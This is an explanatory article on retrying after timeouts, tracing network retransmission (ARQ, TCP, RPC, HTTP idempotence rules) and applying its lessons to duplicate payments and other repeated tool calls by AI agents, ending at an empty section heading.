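# Retrying After a Timeout: From Network Retransmission to Duplicate Actions by AI Agents

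## How networks resend on timeout, and what makes it safe

Retrying after a timeout means resending a message or request when no reply arrives within a set time. Computer networks have done this since the 1960s to carry data over links that lose some of it. A missing reply may mean that the message never arrived, but it may also mean that the message arrived and the reply was lost. In the second case, resending delivers the same message twice, which is a well-known hazard of the practice.

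AI agents now face the same hazard. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing one action after another. The model produces only text, so it can change things outside itself only through tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a payment service or a file system. An agent framework (some papers call it a harness) is the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. Suppose the model issues a tool call for a $200 payment and thirty seconds pass without a reply. The framework or the model may send the request again, and if the payment service had already moved the money, the customer pays twice. Network protocols handle this uncertainty on every link, under conditions that short accounts tend to leave out.

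Protocols that resend on timeout are called automatic repeat request, or ARQ. The sender keeps a copy of each packet, starts a timer, and resends the copy whenever the timer expires, until the receiver returns an acknowledgement, a short reply confirming arrival. Wi-Fi uses ARQ over the radio link, and TCP, the protocol beneath much of the Internet's traffic, uses it between the two computers at the ends of a connection. The sender also attaches a check value computed from the packet's contents. The receiver drops any packet whose contents no longer match that value, so the sender gets no acknowledgement, just as if the packet had been lost.

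### One bit, four cases

In stop-and-wait, the simplest ARQ protocol, the sender transmits one frame (a packet on a single link) and waits for its acknowledgement before sending the next. Adding a one-bit number to each frame gives the alternating bit protocol, which a team at Britain's National Physical Laboratory devised in the late 1960s. The sender numbers successive frames 0, 1, 0, 1, and the receiver stores one bit, the number of the frame it will accept next. If an arriving frame has that number, the receiver passes the contents to the program waiting for them and flips its bit; otherwise it discards the contents. Either way, it returns an acknowledgement with the frame's number. The sender moves on only when it receives an acknowledgement for the current frame.

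Take a sender that transmits the word "book", one letter to a frame, and let something different happen to each letter.

The sender transmits "b" as frame 0. The receiver accepts it, sets its bit to 1 and returns an acknowledgement numbered 0. When the acknowledgement arrives, the sender moves on to the next letter.

The sender transmits the first "o" as frame 1, and the link loses it. The receiver does nothing because it never gets the frame. When the timer runs out, the sender transmits its stored copy, still numbered frame 1, and the receiver accepts it as it would have accepted the original.

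The sender transmits the second "o" as frame 0. The receiver adds the letter and sets its bit to 1, but its acknowledgement is lost on the way back. The sender receives no acknowledgement, so it resends frame 0. Because 0 does not match the stored bit, the receiver discards this copy. It still acknowledges the copy because, as the textbook chapter *Reliable Transmission* explains, the first acknowledgement may have been lost. If the receiver discarded duplicates without acknowledging them, the sender would keep resending the same frame forever.

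The sender transmits the "k" as frame 1. The frame arrives, but the sender's timer fires before the acknowledgement gets back. The sender transmits frame 1 again, and the receiver discards the copy but acknowledges it, so two acknowledgements numbered 1 travel back. When the first arrives, the sender transmits the next frame, numbered 0. When the second arrives, the sender is waiting for an acknowledgement numbered 0, so it ignores the duplicate. If acknowledgements had no numbers, the sender would take the duplicate as confirmation of frame 0, which the link might have lost.

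In the last three cases, the timer ran out before the sender had received anything to show whether the frame had arrived. This is an ambiguous outcome. Stop-and-wait does not resolve the ambiguity at the timeout, and does not need to, because resending is right in every case. If the frame was lost, the copy replaces it, and if the frame arrived, the copy prompts the receiver to send another acknowledgement.

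The example also shows why the receiver cannot detect a resend by comparing contents. Without numbers, a receiver that accepts every frame would turn a resent "o" into "boook", while one that drops any letter equal to the last would write "bok". Two identical frames may be one letter sent twice or two separate letters, and the receiver can tell which only from their numbers.

A common short account has it that networks can resend freely because receiving a packet is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. That gets the matter wrong. Handing "o" to a program that appends letters to a file changes the file every time. What is idempotent is the handling of a numbered frame by a receiver with a memory. Write the receiver's state as a pair (e, t), where e is the stored bit and t the text so far. On receiving a frame with number n and contents d, the receiver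 follows this rule:

- if n = e, the state becomes (1 − e, t + d);
- if n ≠ e, the state stays (e, t).

If the rule is applied twice in a row to the same frame, the second application does nothing, because the first made e differ from n. Without e, nothing would prevent the second append. This protection lasts only until the next new frame, which flips e back. After that, a stray copy of the old frame would match again.

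### The four conditions

Resending is safe, then, because of arrangements around the packet, and there are four of them:

1. The resend is an exact copy of the original under the same number.
2. The receiver remembers what it has accepted.
3. Old copies die out within a known time.
4. Neither end forgets its state.

In ARQ, the sender retransmits bytes it has stored, so the copy is automatically exact. Both the contents and the sequence number must match the original. If the sender put new contents under an old number, a receiver that had accepted the original would discard the new contents but acknowledge them, and the sender would carry on as though they had arrived. If the sender put the old contents under a new number, the receiver would deliver them a second time. The TCP standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (RFC 9293), makes duplicate detection depend on a unique binding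 between data and sequence numbers. TCP numbers every byte it sends, and also numbers the signals that open and close a connection, so that the receiver acts on exactly one copy of each.

This takes little memory. The alternating bit protocol needs one bit. A TCP receiver keeps the number of the next byte it expects, and everything below that number has already arrived. If it is waiting for byte 5,000 and a segment (TCP's word for a packet) arrives with bytes 4,000 to 4,999, the receiver drops it. One number can replace a list of everything the receiver has accepted because the bytes are strictly ordered. A receiver whose messages could come in any order, with no counter running through them, would have to keep the list.

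A protocol with a finite set of sequence numbers must reuse them, which limits how many frames a sender may have in flight. Consider a protocol with eight numbers, 0 to 7, whose receiver accepts frames only in order. A sender transmits eight frames at once and every acknowledgement is lost, so it resends the first frame, numbered 0. The receiver has accepted all eight and is waiting for a ninth, also numbered 0, so it accepts the old frame as new. Limiting the sender to seven frames in flight prevents this error, because after accepting frames 0 to 6 the receiver is waiting for 7 and can identify a resent 0 as old. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that, at a minimum, two different packets still awaiting acknowledgement must never share a number.

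### How long an old copy can survive

Limiting what is in flight deals with copies that arrive in order, but a copy that takes a slow route is harder to handle. In the "book" example, suppose the sender resent the first "o" (frame 1) because of an early timeout, and the network delayed the extra copy. The second "o" arrives as frame 0, and the receiver sets its bit to 1. When the delayed copy arrives, numbered 1, the receiver accepts it as the fourth letter and acknowledges frame 1. The sender takes this as the acknowledgement for "k". When "k" arrives, the receiver discards it as a duplicate. The text reads "booo", and neither end detects an error.

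One bit is therefore enough only on a path that keeps packets in order, which the Internet in general does not do, as LibreTexts' *Building Reliable Transport Stop and Wait* points out. Adding more bits makes numbers repeat less often, but an old packet can still be mistaken for a new one with the same number. Lynch, Mansour and Fekete (1988), in *The Data Link Layer*, proved that if a channel can reorder packets arbitrarily, the headers must be able to grow without limit. A protocol can meet this requirement by never reusing a number, but the numbers then keep getting longer. If there is a known limit on how long a packet can stay in the network, the protocol can instead reuse a number safely once every old copy carrying it has gone.

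TCP takes this approach. Its standard assumes a maximum segment lifetime, the longest time a segment can survive in the network, of two minutes, a figure it describes as an engineering choice. When two computers close a connection, the one that enters the TIME-WAIT state keeps its record of the connection for twice that lifetime, four minutes, before deleting it. The wait is meant to make sure that the other end received the final acknowledgement and to keep delayed segments from the old connection out of a new one between the same two addresses and ports.

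TCP also avoids starting every connection at the same sequence number. It takes the starting number from a counter that ticks about every four microseconds and repeats after about four and a half hours, far longer than any segment should remain in the network. A request to open a connection might also be an old copy, and a receiver that has no record of the last number used cannot tell. This is why TCP uses a three-message handshake, in which the receiver asks the sender to confirm the number before either side treats the connection as open.

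Faster networks let a sender reuse sequence numbers sooner. TCP has 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion, one for each byte. A sender needs four and a half hours to use them all at 2 megabits per second, 34 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and about a third of a second at 100 gigabits per second. The last two times are well inside the two-minute lifetime, so a segment could in principle still be in the network when its numbers are reused. Fast connections therefore add a timestamp to each segment, and the receiver uses it to reject old duplicates that the sequence number alone would let through.

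### When a host forgets

Everything so far assumes that both ends remember their sequence numbers. A computer that crashes and restarts with its memory wiped no longer knows which number it last sent or accepted. The TCP standard has such a computer wait one full segment lifetime, called the "quiet time", before sending anything, so that its old segments can disappear from the network. A computer that restarts with its numbers intact doesn't need to wait.

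Fekete, Lynch and colleagues (1993) proved in *The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes* that no protocol can manage without the wait. As Varghese and Jayaram (2000) restate the theorem in *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*, no protocol for reliable delivery over a link works correctly if crashes wipe the hosts' memory and the link can lose packets. Three of the four researchers on the 1993 paper had already published a proof in the 1988 report, and that proof requires little of the protocol. Every message sent while the link and hosts stay up must eventually arrive, none may arrive twice, and none may arrive that nobody sent. Messages need not arrive in order, and the link is assumed never to reorder packets.

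The argument compares two histories. In the first, the sender transmits a message, the receiver delivers it, and the links are then empty. In the second, a chosen series of crashes brings both hosts to the same states as in the first, again with empty links, but a message is still undelivered. (The states may differ in the contents of messages, but the proof assumes that these contents don't affect the protocol's behaviour.) Since the protocol must deliver every message, the second history has to continue with a delivery, even if nobody submits another message. The hosts in the first history are in the same states, so they can also deliver something, even though no message is outstanding. This delivery is either a second copy of the first message or a message that nobody sent.

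Varghese and Jayaram explain how crashes could bring about the second history. A host that has just crashed always restarts in the same initial state, so if it receives the same packets as before, it can send the same replies. Suppose the receiver crashes and then sends the opening packets of its half of an old exchange. If the sender crashes and receives those packets, it sends what it sent the first time. When those packets reach a receiver that has just crashed again, it sends one packet more than it did before. After enough repetitions, the link towards the sender holds the receiver's entire half of a conversation, from the handshake to the final acknowledgement. Now suppose both hosts crash once more, and the sender restarts and transmits a new message. The link can lose every packet the sender transmits, and the old replies will still complete the handshake and acknowledge a message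 that never arrived.

A protocol can get around the theorem by relaxing any one of its assumptions. The smallest change is to add one bit of storage that survives a crash. Lynch and colleagues cite a protocol by Baratz and Segall that works correctly with that bit and fails without it. Waiting for old packets to expire, as in TCP's quiet time, also works, but it relies on a time limit that the theorem rules out, and in a large network the delay on every restart can be noticeable. A host can also mark each restart with a random number, which makes confusion unlikely but not impossible. Varghese and Jayaram call this option delicate, because a generator seeded with the machine's address produces the same numbers after every crash, and one seeded with the clock needs a clock that kept running during the crash.

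The theorem shows what an unlucky series of crashes can do but doesn't estimate how often one occurs. In practice the risk to TCP is small. According to the RFC Editor's text, most current implementations don't need quiet time, partly because randomised numbers make a clash unlikely and partly because a reboot often takes longer than a segment lifetime. But a rebooted host still has no memory of what it did, so it is protected only by elapsed time or by its numbers happening not to clash.

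### Delivered once, carried out once

Three terms describe how many times a requested action takes effect. At-most-once means it takes effect once or not at all, which a sender can guarantee by never resending. At-least-once means it takes effect one or more times, which is the result when the sender resends until it gets an acknowledgement and the receiver keeps no record of what it has accepted. Exactly-once requires the sender to keep resending until it gets an acknowledgement and the receiver to keep that record. Stop-and-wait does both for frames, and course slides from the University of Illinois (2015) describe its goal as "guaranteed, at-most-once delivery".

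The textbook chapter *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* (1993) guarantees exactly-once delivery only in the absence of crashes, and allows messages and acknowledgements to be lost when one occurs. The surviving bit in Baratz and Segall's protocol does not change this, because the definition of correctness that Lynch and colleagues use requires delivery only of messages whose sender does not crash afterwards. Real senders also give up after a limited number of attempts or amount of time. The last unacknowledged message may or may not have arrived, and the protocol can no longer hide that uncertainty from the program using it.

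A larger gap lies between delivering a message and doing what it asks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) bases this distinction on experience with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. The ARPANET returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered to a host, but this was never very helpful to applications. They needed confirmation that the host had acted on the message, since much can go wrong between arrival and completion. Only the target application can give that confirmation. Alternatively, the host could take responsibility for completing the action once it accepts the message. According to the paper, this works for some applications, but it fails where the application may refuse the request, or where the action should go ahead only if actions on other machines succeed.

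The same gap limits what a network can do about duplicates. It can suppress every copy that its own resending creates and still deliver a request twice, because the sending program may have its own retry procedure. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a remote user who, puzzled by the lack of response, starts a second login. The second login has new sequence numbers, so the network handles it as a different message and delivers it. They make the same observation about a program that restarts a transaction because the other end seems to have crashed. If the real problem is a lost or long-delayed acknowledgement, the retried request is a duplicate that only the application can discover. Similarly, if an agent framework repeats a payment request after a timeout, TCP will deliver both requests intact, each exactly once.

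## Does the rule carry over from packets to actions?

When TCP delivers two payment requests, whether money moves twice depends on the payment service and the software that sent them. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's $240 invoice and append a line recording the payment to a text file. The model issues both tool calls in one turn. The append succeeds, so the file now lists the invoice as paid, but the payment call returns nothing for thirty seconds and the framework reports a timeout to the model. A network protocol would send the request again. Doing that here may pay the supplier twice, and repeating the whole turn would certainly add a second line to the file.

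### What the timeout can hide

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, separates the outcomes that a failed call can conceal. Behind the timeout on the $240 payment there are four:

- The service did not execute the payment, perhaps because the request never arrived.
- The service paid, and the network lost the reply. This is a lost acknowledgement.
- The payment is still in progress and will go through after the agent has stopped waiting. This is a late commit.
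- The service carried out part of the request. If the agent had sent three invoices in one batch, the service might have paid two of them before the connection broke.

Li tested whether agents can tell such cases apart, using a sandbox called LIMBO. It simulates six services, such as billing, email and software deployment, and keeps a ledger, hidden from the agent, of what took effect. Some trials came in pairs that differed only in whether a timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of the same trial. The timeout response couldn't help agents distinguish the cases, because it is identical byte for byte in both. An explicit error can be just as uninformative. LIMBO returns HTTP 500, the general code for a server error, after some writes that failed and some that succeeded.

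Redelivery is worse because it gives the agent no sign of a problem. The transport delivers the payment request twice, the service pays twice, and the agent receives an ordinary confirmation. A policy for handling timeouts can't help because no timeout occurs.

### How often the payment has already gone through

A simple model gives a feel for the odds. Suppose the network loses a request with probability p. If the request arrives, the service always pays, and the network then loses the reply with probability q. A timeout occurs if the request is lost, or if it arrives and the reply is lost, so its probability is p + (1 − p)q. The share of timeouts in which the supplier has already been paid is

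(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q).

When p and q are both 1%, this is about 50%, so an agent that treats the timeout as a failed payment is wrong about half the time.

An agent that resends until it gets a reply makes one payment with the first request to arrive. With probability q, the reply is lost and the agent makes a second payment. With probability q², the first two replies are lost and it makes a third, and so on. The average number of payments per invoice is 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q). Lost requests delay the payment but don't add payments, so the average doesn't depend on p.

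The table applies this to 10,000 invoices, with a second case in which requests are lost less often and replies more often.

| | p = 1%, q = 1% | p = 0.1%, q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts on the first attempt | 199 | 210 |
| Share of those already paid | 50% | 95% |
| Surplus payments if the agent resends until acknowledged | 101 | 204 |
| Unpaid invoices if the agent never retries | 100 | 10 |

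In the first column, the two policies lead to about the same number of mistakes, but of opposite kinds. Limiting the agent to one retry cuts the unpaid invoices to 1 but still produces 98 double payments. In the second column, retrying clearly leads to more mistakes. That case is plausible because a reply that arrives after the framework has stopped waiting is effectively lost, so a short time limit raises q without changing p.

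The probabilities are illustrative, and the model leaves out late commits, partial execution and redelivery. It also treats each attempt as independent, whereas real failures cluster. If a fault lets requests in but blocks all replies for an hour, q is 1 for that hour. An agent that resends until it gets a reply would then pay the same invoice repeatedly until the fault clears or the agent reaches a retry limit.

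### The argument against resending

The case against applying the network rule to tool calls rests on four premises:

1. Silence does not show whether the action happened.
2. A repeat is harmless only if the action is idempotent or the receiver recognises the repeat.
3. Many tools meet neither requirement.
4. An agent's retry may not be a copy of its first request.

The first three claims are enough to show that an agent that resends after every timeout will sometimes act twice. The fourth shows that this can happen even with tools that recognise repeated requests. All four are broadly right, but each has exceptions where the network rule does carry over.

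### Whether more messages can remove the doubt

Further confirmations cannot remove the ambiguity, as shown by the two generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray put into its familiar form in 1978. Two divisions of an army are on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that B got the message. B sends a confirmation but will not move without knowing that A received it, and so on.

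Halpern and Moses give a short proof in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. It needs at least one, or B would never learn of the attack. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if the messenger had been captured. Because the generals always attack together, the other general must then attack without having received it. A plan with one fewer message would therefore work, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest. Each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge. B knows of the plan, then A knows that B knows, and so on without end.

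Safe retries are still possible. The generals need to act together, each certain of the other, whereas the agent only needs the service to pay the supplier once and needs to receive one confirmation. If the agent keeps resending the request and the service recognises the repeats, both needs are met as soon as one request and one reply get through. The service may never find out whether its last reply arrived, but the supplier has still been paid only once. The proof does show that no protocol can guarantee that the agent will never be left in doubt when messages stop arriving.

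Many failures are not silent. *Request Reliability Mechanisms in HTTP/2* describes two ways that HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that carries web requests, lets a server tell a client that a request was not processed. A server that is closing a connection can send the highest request number it might have processed, and the client can safely retry any request with a higher number. The server can also refuse an individual request before doing any work on it. Collins (2014), writing to the group that drafted the standard, quoted its rule that a server must not report a request as unprocessed unless it can guarantee this. An agent that receives such a refusal can therefore retry a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through. But the network can lose the refusal, and a server that has crashed doesn't send one.

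A second objection comes from the research that established how programs call each other across a network. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system built at Xerox that let a program run a procedure on another computer much as it would run a local one. While the caller waits for a result, its machine sends probe packets, the first after slightly more than one round trip and later ones at growing intervals of up to five minutes. The caller keeps waiting, with no time limit, as long as the other machine acknowledges the probes, so slowness alone never makes the outcome ambiguous. By this standard, an agent framework that gives up after thirty seconds creates some of the ambiguity itself.

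Probes cannot detect a procedure that is stuck in a loop, and if the other end stops responding, they cannot show whether the procedure ran. Birrell and Nelson wrote that if a call returns, the procedure has run precisely once, but if the caller gets an error report, the procedure has run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". A careful design can therefore make ambiguous outcomes much rarer and limit them to two possibilities, but a crash or a broken connection still leaves the caller unable to tell whether the supplier was paid.

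### What it takes for a repeat to be harmless

Birrell and Nelson's guarantee that a failed call has not run twice depends on the receiving machine recognising repeats. Every call carries an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The receiving machine records the last number from each process and discards any call whose number is not higher. One number per process is enough, because a process never starts a new call before the previous one returns. The machine can delete a process's number after about five minutes of inactivity, since no retransmitted call should still be on its way. If the machine crashes and restarts, an identifier that callers obtained before the crash no longer matches, so an old call fails instead of running again.

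The system applies the network's conditions for safe resending to procedures that can do anything, including move money, which shows that resending can be safe for more than packets. But the software at both ends must be written to cooperate, and calls must come one at a time. An agent that issues three payments in one turn breaks the second requirement. If the third request arrived first, a table holding only the latest number would reject the other two as old. The service would need an identifier for each payment and a record of all recent identifiers.

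Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) instead describes a remote call system that offers at-least-once semantics and relies on programmers to call only idempotent procedures. That works for looking up an account balance but would work poorly for paying invoices, because a retry could pay the same invoice twice.

Agents and services cannot leave the job of recognising repeats to the network. This follows from the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer and colleagues set out in 1984. Some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A partial version in a lower layer can improve performance, but the applications still have to do the full job. The paper's main example is copying a file between computers. However reliable the network is, a disk or a buffer at either end can corrupt the data, so the program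 has to read back the finished copy and compare checksums. At MIT, programmers relied on a network that checked data on each hop between gateways. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between internal buffers, where no check applied. The errors damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

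The network treats a repeated payment request as a new message, so the payment service has to recognise the duplicate. Saltzer and colleagues point out that once the service can do this, the same mechanism also removes duplicates that arise inside the network. In their own storage system, SWALLOW, each write named an object and a version, which was enough to detect a repeat, so the layer beneath did not suppress duplicates. This is the most useful part of the argument for agents, because a service that recognises repeated payments also protects against redelivery by the network, which nothing on the agent's side can detect.

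Moors adds in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that trust matters in deciding where to put a function. Here the agent's owner has to trust the service, because nobody outside it can inspect its record of past requests.

The best objection to the premise is that a repeat may not need to be harmless, so long as it is rare and someone corrects it. Saltzer and colleagues make this point about banks. A bank audits its accounts anyway, and the audit will catch coordination errors along with other errors, so a cheap method that makes coordination errors very rare may be preferable to an expensive one that eliminates them. The same reasoning could justify an agent that resends and leaves the accounts department to correct the occasional double payment.

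This is reasonable where an audit exists and the damage can be reversed. But an audit catches a duplicate only if the records disagree. If the agent repeats only the payment, the bank statement shows two debits and the payments file shows one line, so comparing them exposes the error. If the agent repeats the whole turn, both records show two payments of $240, and someone would have to check the invoices to find the mistake. Suppliers usually complain about a missed payment but may not report a double one. Some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone even if an audit finds them.

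### How many tools meet the requirement

LIMBO illustrates typical tools with simulated services that follow common practice, but it is not a survey. In its standard version, the operations for making a charge and for posting on one social platform accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat. A few other operations, such as refunds, are naturally idempotent. Calls to send an email, open a ticket, start a deployment or do an ordinary append to a file repeat the action each time they succeed.

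The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that MCP, the standard that connects many agents to their tools, does not directly enforce idempotency. The responsibility falls on the client side, where the guidance warns that developers may implement idempotency badly or overlook it.

A revision in July 2026 moved MCP further from the way ARQ works. Until then, a client whose connection broke while a reply was arriving could reconnect and collect what it had missed. The revised Model Context Protocol (2026) removes that facility, so the client must send a new request with a new identifier, whereas an ARQ sender would reuse the old number. The revision also abolished sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, any request can now go to any copy of the server, even if the copies share no storage. A retried payment may thus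 reach a copy with no record of the first one. A tool can still guard against duplicates by accepting a key among its ordinary arguments and keeping a record that all copies of the server consult, but the protocol does not require this.

An agent framework cannot make up for a tool that does not recognise repeated requests. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that keeping a careful local record of requests does not give a remote service this ability. For example, a framework can record that it has sent a payment twice, but it cannot make the service execute the payment only once.

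However, the tools where duplicates cost the most tend to offer protection against them. LIMBO's billing service copies the rules of Stripe, a large payment company, which accepts keys. The stronger models that Li tested attached a key in 98% of the trials where a write accepted one, without being told to. If the service in the running example accepts keys, the payment is safe to repeat and the file append is the greater risk, even though the payment looks more dangerous. So the fact that many tools lack protection doesn't mean that most of the money is at risk. Whether a retry is safe depends on the tool, and an agent that handles all timeouts the same way will get some of them wrong.

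### When the retry is not a copy

A TCP sender retransmits bytes it has stored, whereas a language model that decides to retry writes a new request. It may describe the payment differently, or switch from a bank transfer to a card because it takes the timeout to mean that the transfer failed. A service that compares the contents of requests would then be unable to tell the retry from payment of a second invoice from the same supplier.

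Keys prevent duplicate actions only if the agent reuses the same key when it retries. In two retries in Li's trials, the agent made up a new key, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one, which accurately labeled the request as a retry but defeated the purpose of the key. Both times, the original request was still in progress and the action took effect twice.

Two cases are few, and in several hundred other retries in Li's results, the agents reused the original key and produced no duplicates. A framework can also remove the risk by storing the request and resending it unchanged, without involving the model. Many client libraries already do this.

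But ARQ also requires the receiver to recognize an exact copy as a duplicate. If the service keeps no record of requests, the copy causes a second payment, and the model isn't told that there was a retry. Automatic resending also doesn't stop the model from retrying the call itself. Suppose a library retries a timed-out call three times before reporting failure, and the model then issues the payment again. The service may receive eight requests for one $240 invoice. If the library generates a new key for each tool call, each set of four requests has its own key, and even a service that handles keys correctly will pay twice.

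## Which actions can be repeated without harm

Some tool calls carry no such risk. If those eight requests had told an accounting service to mark the $240 invoice as paid, the invoice would have ended up marked as paid, just as it would after a single request. The service would have needed no keys or record of earlier requests, because the repeats would have changed nothing.

### What idempotent means

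Write x for the state of a service before it carries out a request, and f(x) for the state afterwards. The request is idempotent if, for every state x,

f(f(x)) = f(x).

A function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x), meaning that repeating it changes nothing. Checking one repeat is enough, because every later repeat also starts from f(x). The arguments are part of f, so "set the balance to $500" and "set the balance to $600" are different functions, and both are idempotent. The formula comes from mathematics, and Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Idempotent Receiver* applies it to messages.

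Each HTTP request names a method. GET reads something, PUT replaces it, DELETE removes it, and POST hands data to the server to process in its own way. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if the client asks for no change, and as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Every safe method, such as GET, is idempotent. PUT and DELETE are also idempotent, but they are not safe because they ask the server to change something.

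An idempotent request may return a different response when repeated. A second DELETE can return "not found", but HTTP still counts it as idempotent because the file remains deleted. The specification of NFS version 3, a protocol for using files on another computer, is stricter. As reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Duplicate request cache*, it calls for equivalent results and treats operations that may fail on a second try as non-idempotent. By the formula above, creating a file with a tool that refuses existing names is idempotent, because the failed repeat leaves the first file unchanged. But the stricter definition matters for agents, because a model that receives "file already exists" may not infer that its own first request created the file, and may write a second one under another name.

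Reversibility is also separate from idempotence. Subtracting $240 reverses an addition of $240, but running the addition twice adds $480 in total. Deleting a file that has no backup is idempotent but irreversible. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the second charge still happened.

### HTTP's rule on retries

Fielding lets a client automatically repeat a request that uses an idempotent method if the connection fails before the client can read the response. With other methods, a client should not retry automatically unless it knows that the particular request is idempotent or can detect that the server never applied the original. A proxy, which forwards requests on behalf of others, must not automatically retry non-idempotent requests. A client also should not automatically retry a failed automatic retry. Under that limit, the library in the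 earlier example would have sent two requests for each tool call instead of four.

The rule used to be stricter. The previous version, which Nottingham quotes in a draft on HTTP retries, used "must not" where the current one uses "should not", which allows exceptions. Nottingham reports that some clients do retry automatically, but not consistently. According to the current standard, some clients guess that they can resend a POST because the connection closed before any of the response arrived. But the same thing can happen when the server has acted on the request and its acknowledgement was lost, so resending the request can pay an invoice twice.

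The exception for requests that the server never applied needs care because of late commits. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how models handle timeouts, close this gap. Let W be the set of all situations compatible with what the agent has observed and what the service guarantees. Unless an idempotency key protects the retry, they require

for every w in W: Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w).

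The rule allows a retry only if the original attempt ended without effect in every situation the agent cannot rule out. If a payment request times out and a search finds no payment, the agent still may not retry if the payment could be in progress. The rule makes no exception for actions that are idempotent by nature, but this doesn't affect RetryBench, since all four of its tasks create something new.

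Method names are only a guide to what a request does. A careless developer can build a web page that deletes a record in response to a GET, and a harmless search may be sent as a POST because its terms are too long for a web address. HTTP now has a method for such searches called QUERY, which is safe and idempotent and can carry the search terms in the request body. QUERY became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, according to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*.

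### Sorting an agent's actions

The table applies the definition to common tool calls, assuming that the repeat is an exact copy and nothing else happens in between.

| Action | Idempotent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a file | Yes | The repeat replaces the contents with the same contents |
| Append a line to a file | No | Each request adds a line |
| Create a file | Depends on the tool | A tool may refuse an existing name, or pick a new name and create a second file |
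| Patch a file | Depends on the edit | The edit may or may not apply again to its own result |
| Delete a file by name | Yes | The file is already gone |
| Insert a database row | Usually not | The database adds another row, unless a unique value supplied by the caller blocks it |
| Upsert a row (update it if it exists, insert it if not) | Yes, with fixed values | The repeat finds the row and writes the same values |
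| Set a balance to $500 | Yes | The balance is already $500 |
| Add $240 to a balance | No | Each request adds $240 |
| Charge a card | No | Each request takes the money again |
| Send an email | No | Each request sends another message |
| Start a deployment | No | Each request starts another run |

Patches are the least predictable actions to repeat. If an editing tool replaces "unpaid" with "paid", repeating the edit changes nothing because no "unpaid" remains. If it replaces "$240" with "$2400", repeating the edit produces "$24000" because the new text still contains "$240". A repeated edit can change the text again even when the new text doesn't contain the old. For example, replacing every double space with a single one turns four spaces into two, and repeating the edit turns those two into one.

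In Li's sandbox, a timeout can leave half of a batch of database inserts in place, so resending the whole batch duplicates that half. Resending a batch of upserts would be safe as long as each one writes fixed values. An upsert that adds 1 to a counter when it finds the row is no safer to repeat than an increment.

A request for a full refund identifies a particular charge, so a service can refuse to refund it twice. But a request to charge $240 to a card specifies only the card and the amount, so a retry looks the same as a request for next month's charge.

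Whether a deployment is idempotent can depend on what counts as state. Installing version 2.3 twice leaves the servers running version 2.3, so the action is idempotent if state means only the installed version. But the second run may restart the servers and run the setup scripts again, and the service will then list two runs.

### A harmless repeat can still cost money

Every practical definition of idempotence ignores some changes to a system's state. Fielding allows a server to log each request separately or keep a history of revisions. Helland (2012), in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, also disregards logs, fragmented memory and the computing time used by repeats. Without such exclusions, almost nothing would qualify as idempotent, since even a read adds a line to a log.

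The definition leaves out effects that may still matter to the agent's owner. Setting a support ticket to "resolved" twice leaves the same status, but if the service emails the customer after every update, the customer gets two emails. A search that changes nothing may carry a fee each time. Helland similarly describes baking a cake from a shopping list as idempotent if you don't care about money. The HTTP specification's example of a safe request with a side effect is a click on an advertisement, which often charges the advertiser's account.

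When the HTTP working group considered adding "on the server" to its definition of idempotent, Mougin (2013) objected that a request's intended effect may go far beyond the server, so a method could be idempotent for the server's state but not for the rest of the world. The current standard includes the phrase. That wording suits a client that wants to know whether the stored data will be right, but an agent needs to consider everything the request triggers, including emails and charges.

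### When someone else acts in between

The equation f(f(x)) = f(x) also assumes that nothing happens between the two requests. Suppose an agent sets the reorder level for a spare part to 1, and the reply is lost. A warehouse manager then sets the level to 2. The agent retries, and the level goes back to 1. If f is "set to 1" and g is "set to 2", the service has computed f(g(f(x))), which is 1, whereas without the retry the result would have been g(f(x)), which is 2. For a retry to be harmless here, an action has to satisfy

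f(g(f(x))) = g(f(x))

for every change g that others might make in the meantime. "Set to 1" doesn't.

Deleting a file by name can also cause harm when repeated. If the agent deletes report.txt and another program writes a new report.txt before the retry, the retry deletes the new file. A request that takes effect late can do similar damage without any retry. Suppose the agent's request to set a level to 1 times out, and the agent sets it to 3 instead. If the first request then takes effect, it overwrites the newer value.

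Whether the manager has lost anything depends on what the manager saw before changing the level. *Automated Verification of Idempotence for Stateful Serverless Applications* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies cloud platforms that automatically rerun a function when it fails. It accepts a run with retries if some run without retries could have produced the same observable behaviour. If the manager set the level to 2 without looking at it first, the retry passes this test, because a single slow request from the agent could also have arrived after the manager's and left the level at 1. If the manager saw the 1 and corrected it to 2, the retry fails, because the agent's write must have happened before the manager looked, and without a retry the level would have stayed at 2.

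### Sequences of harmless steps

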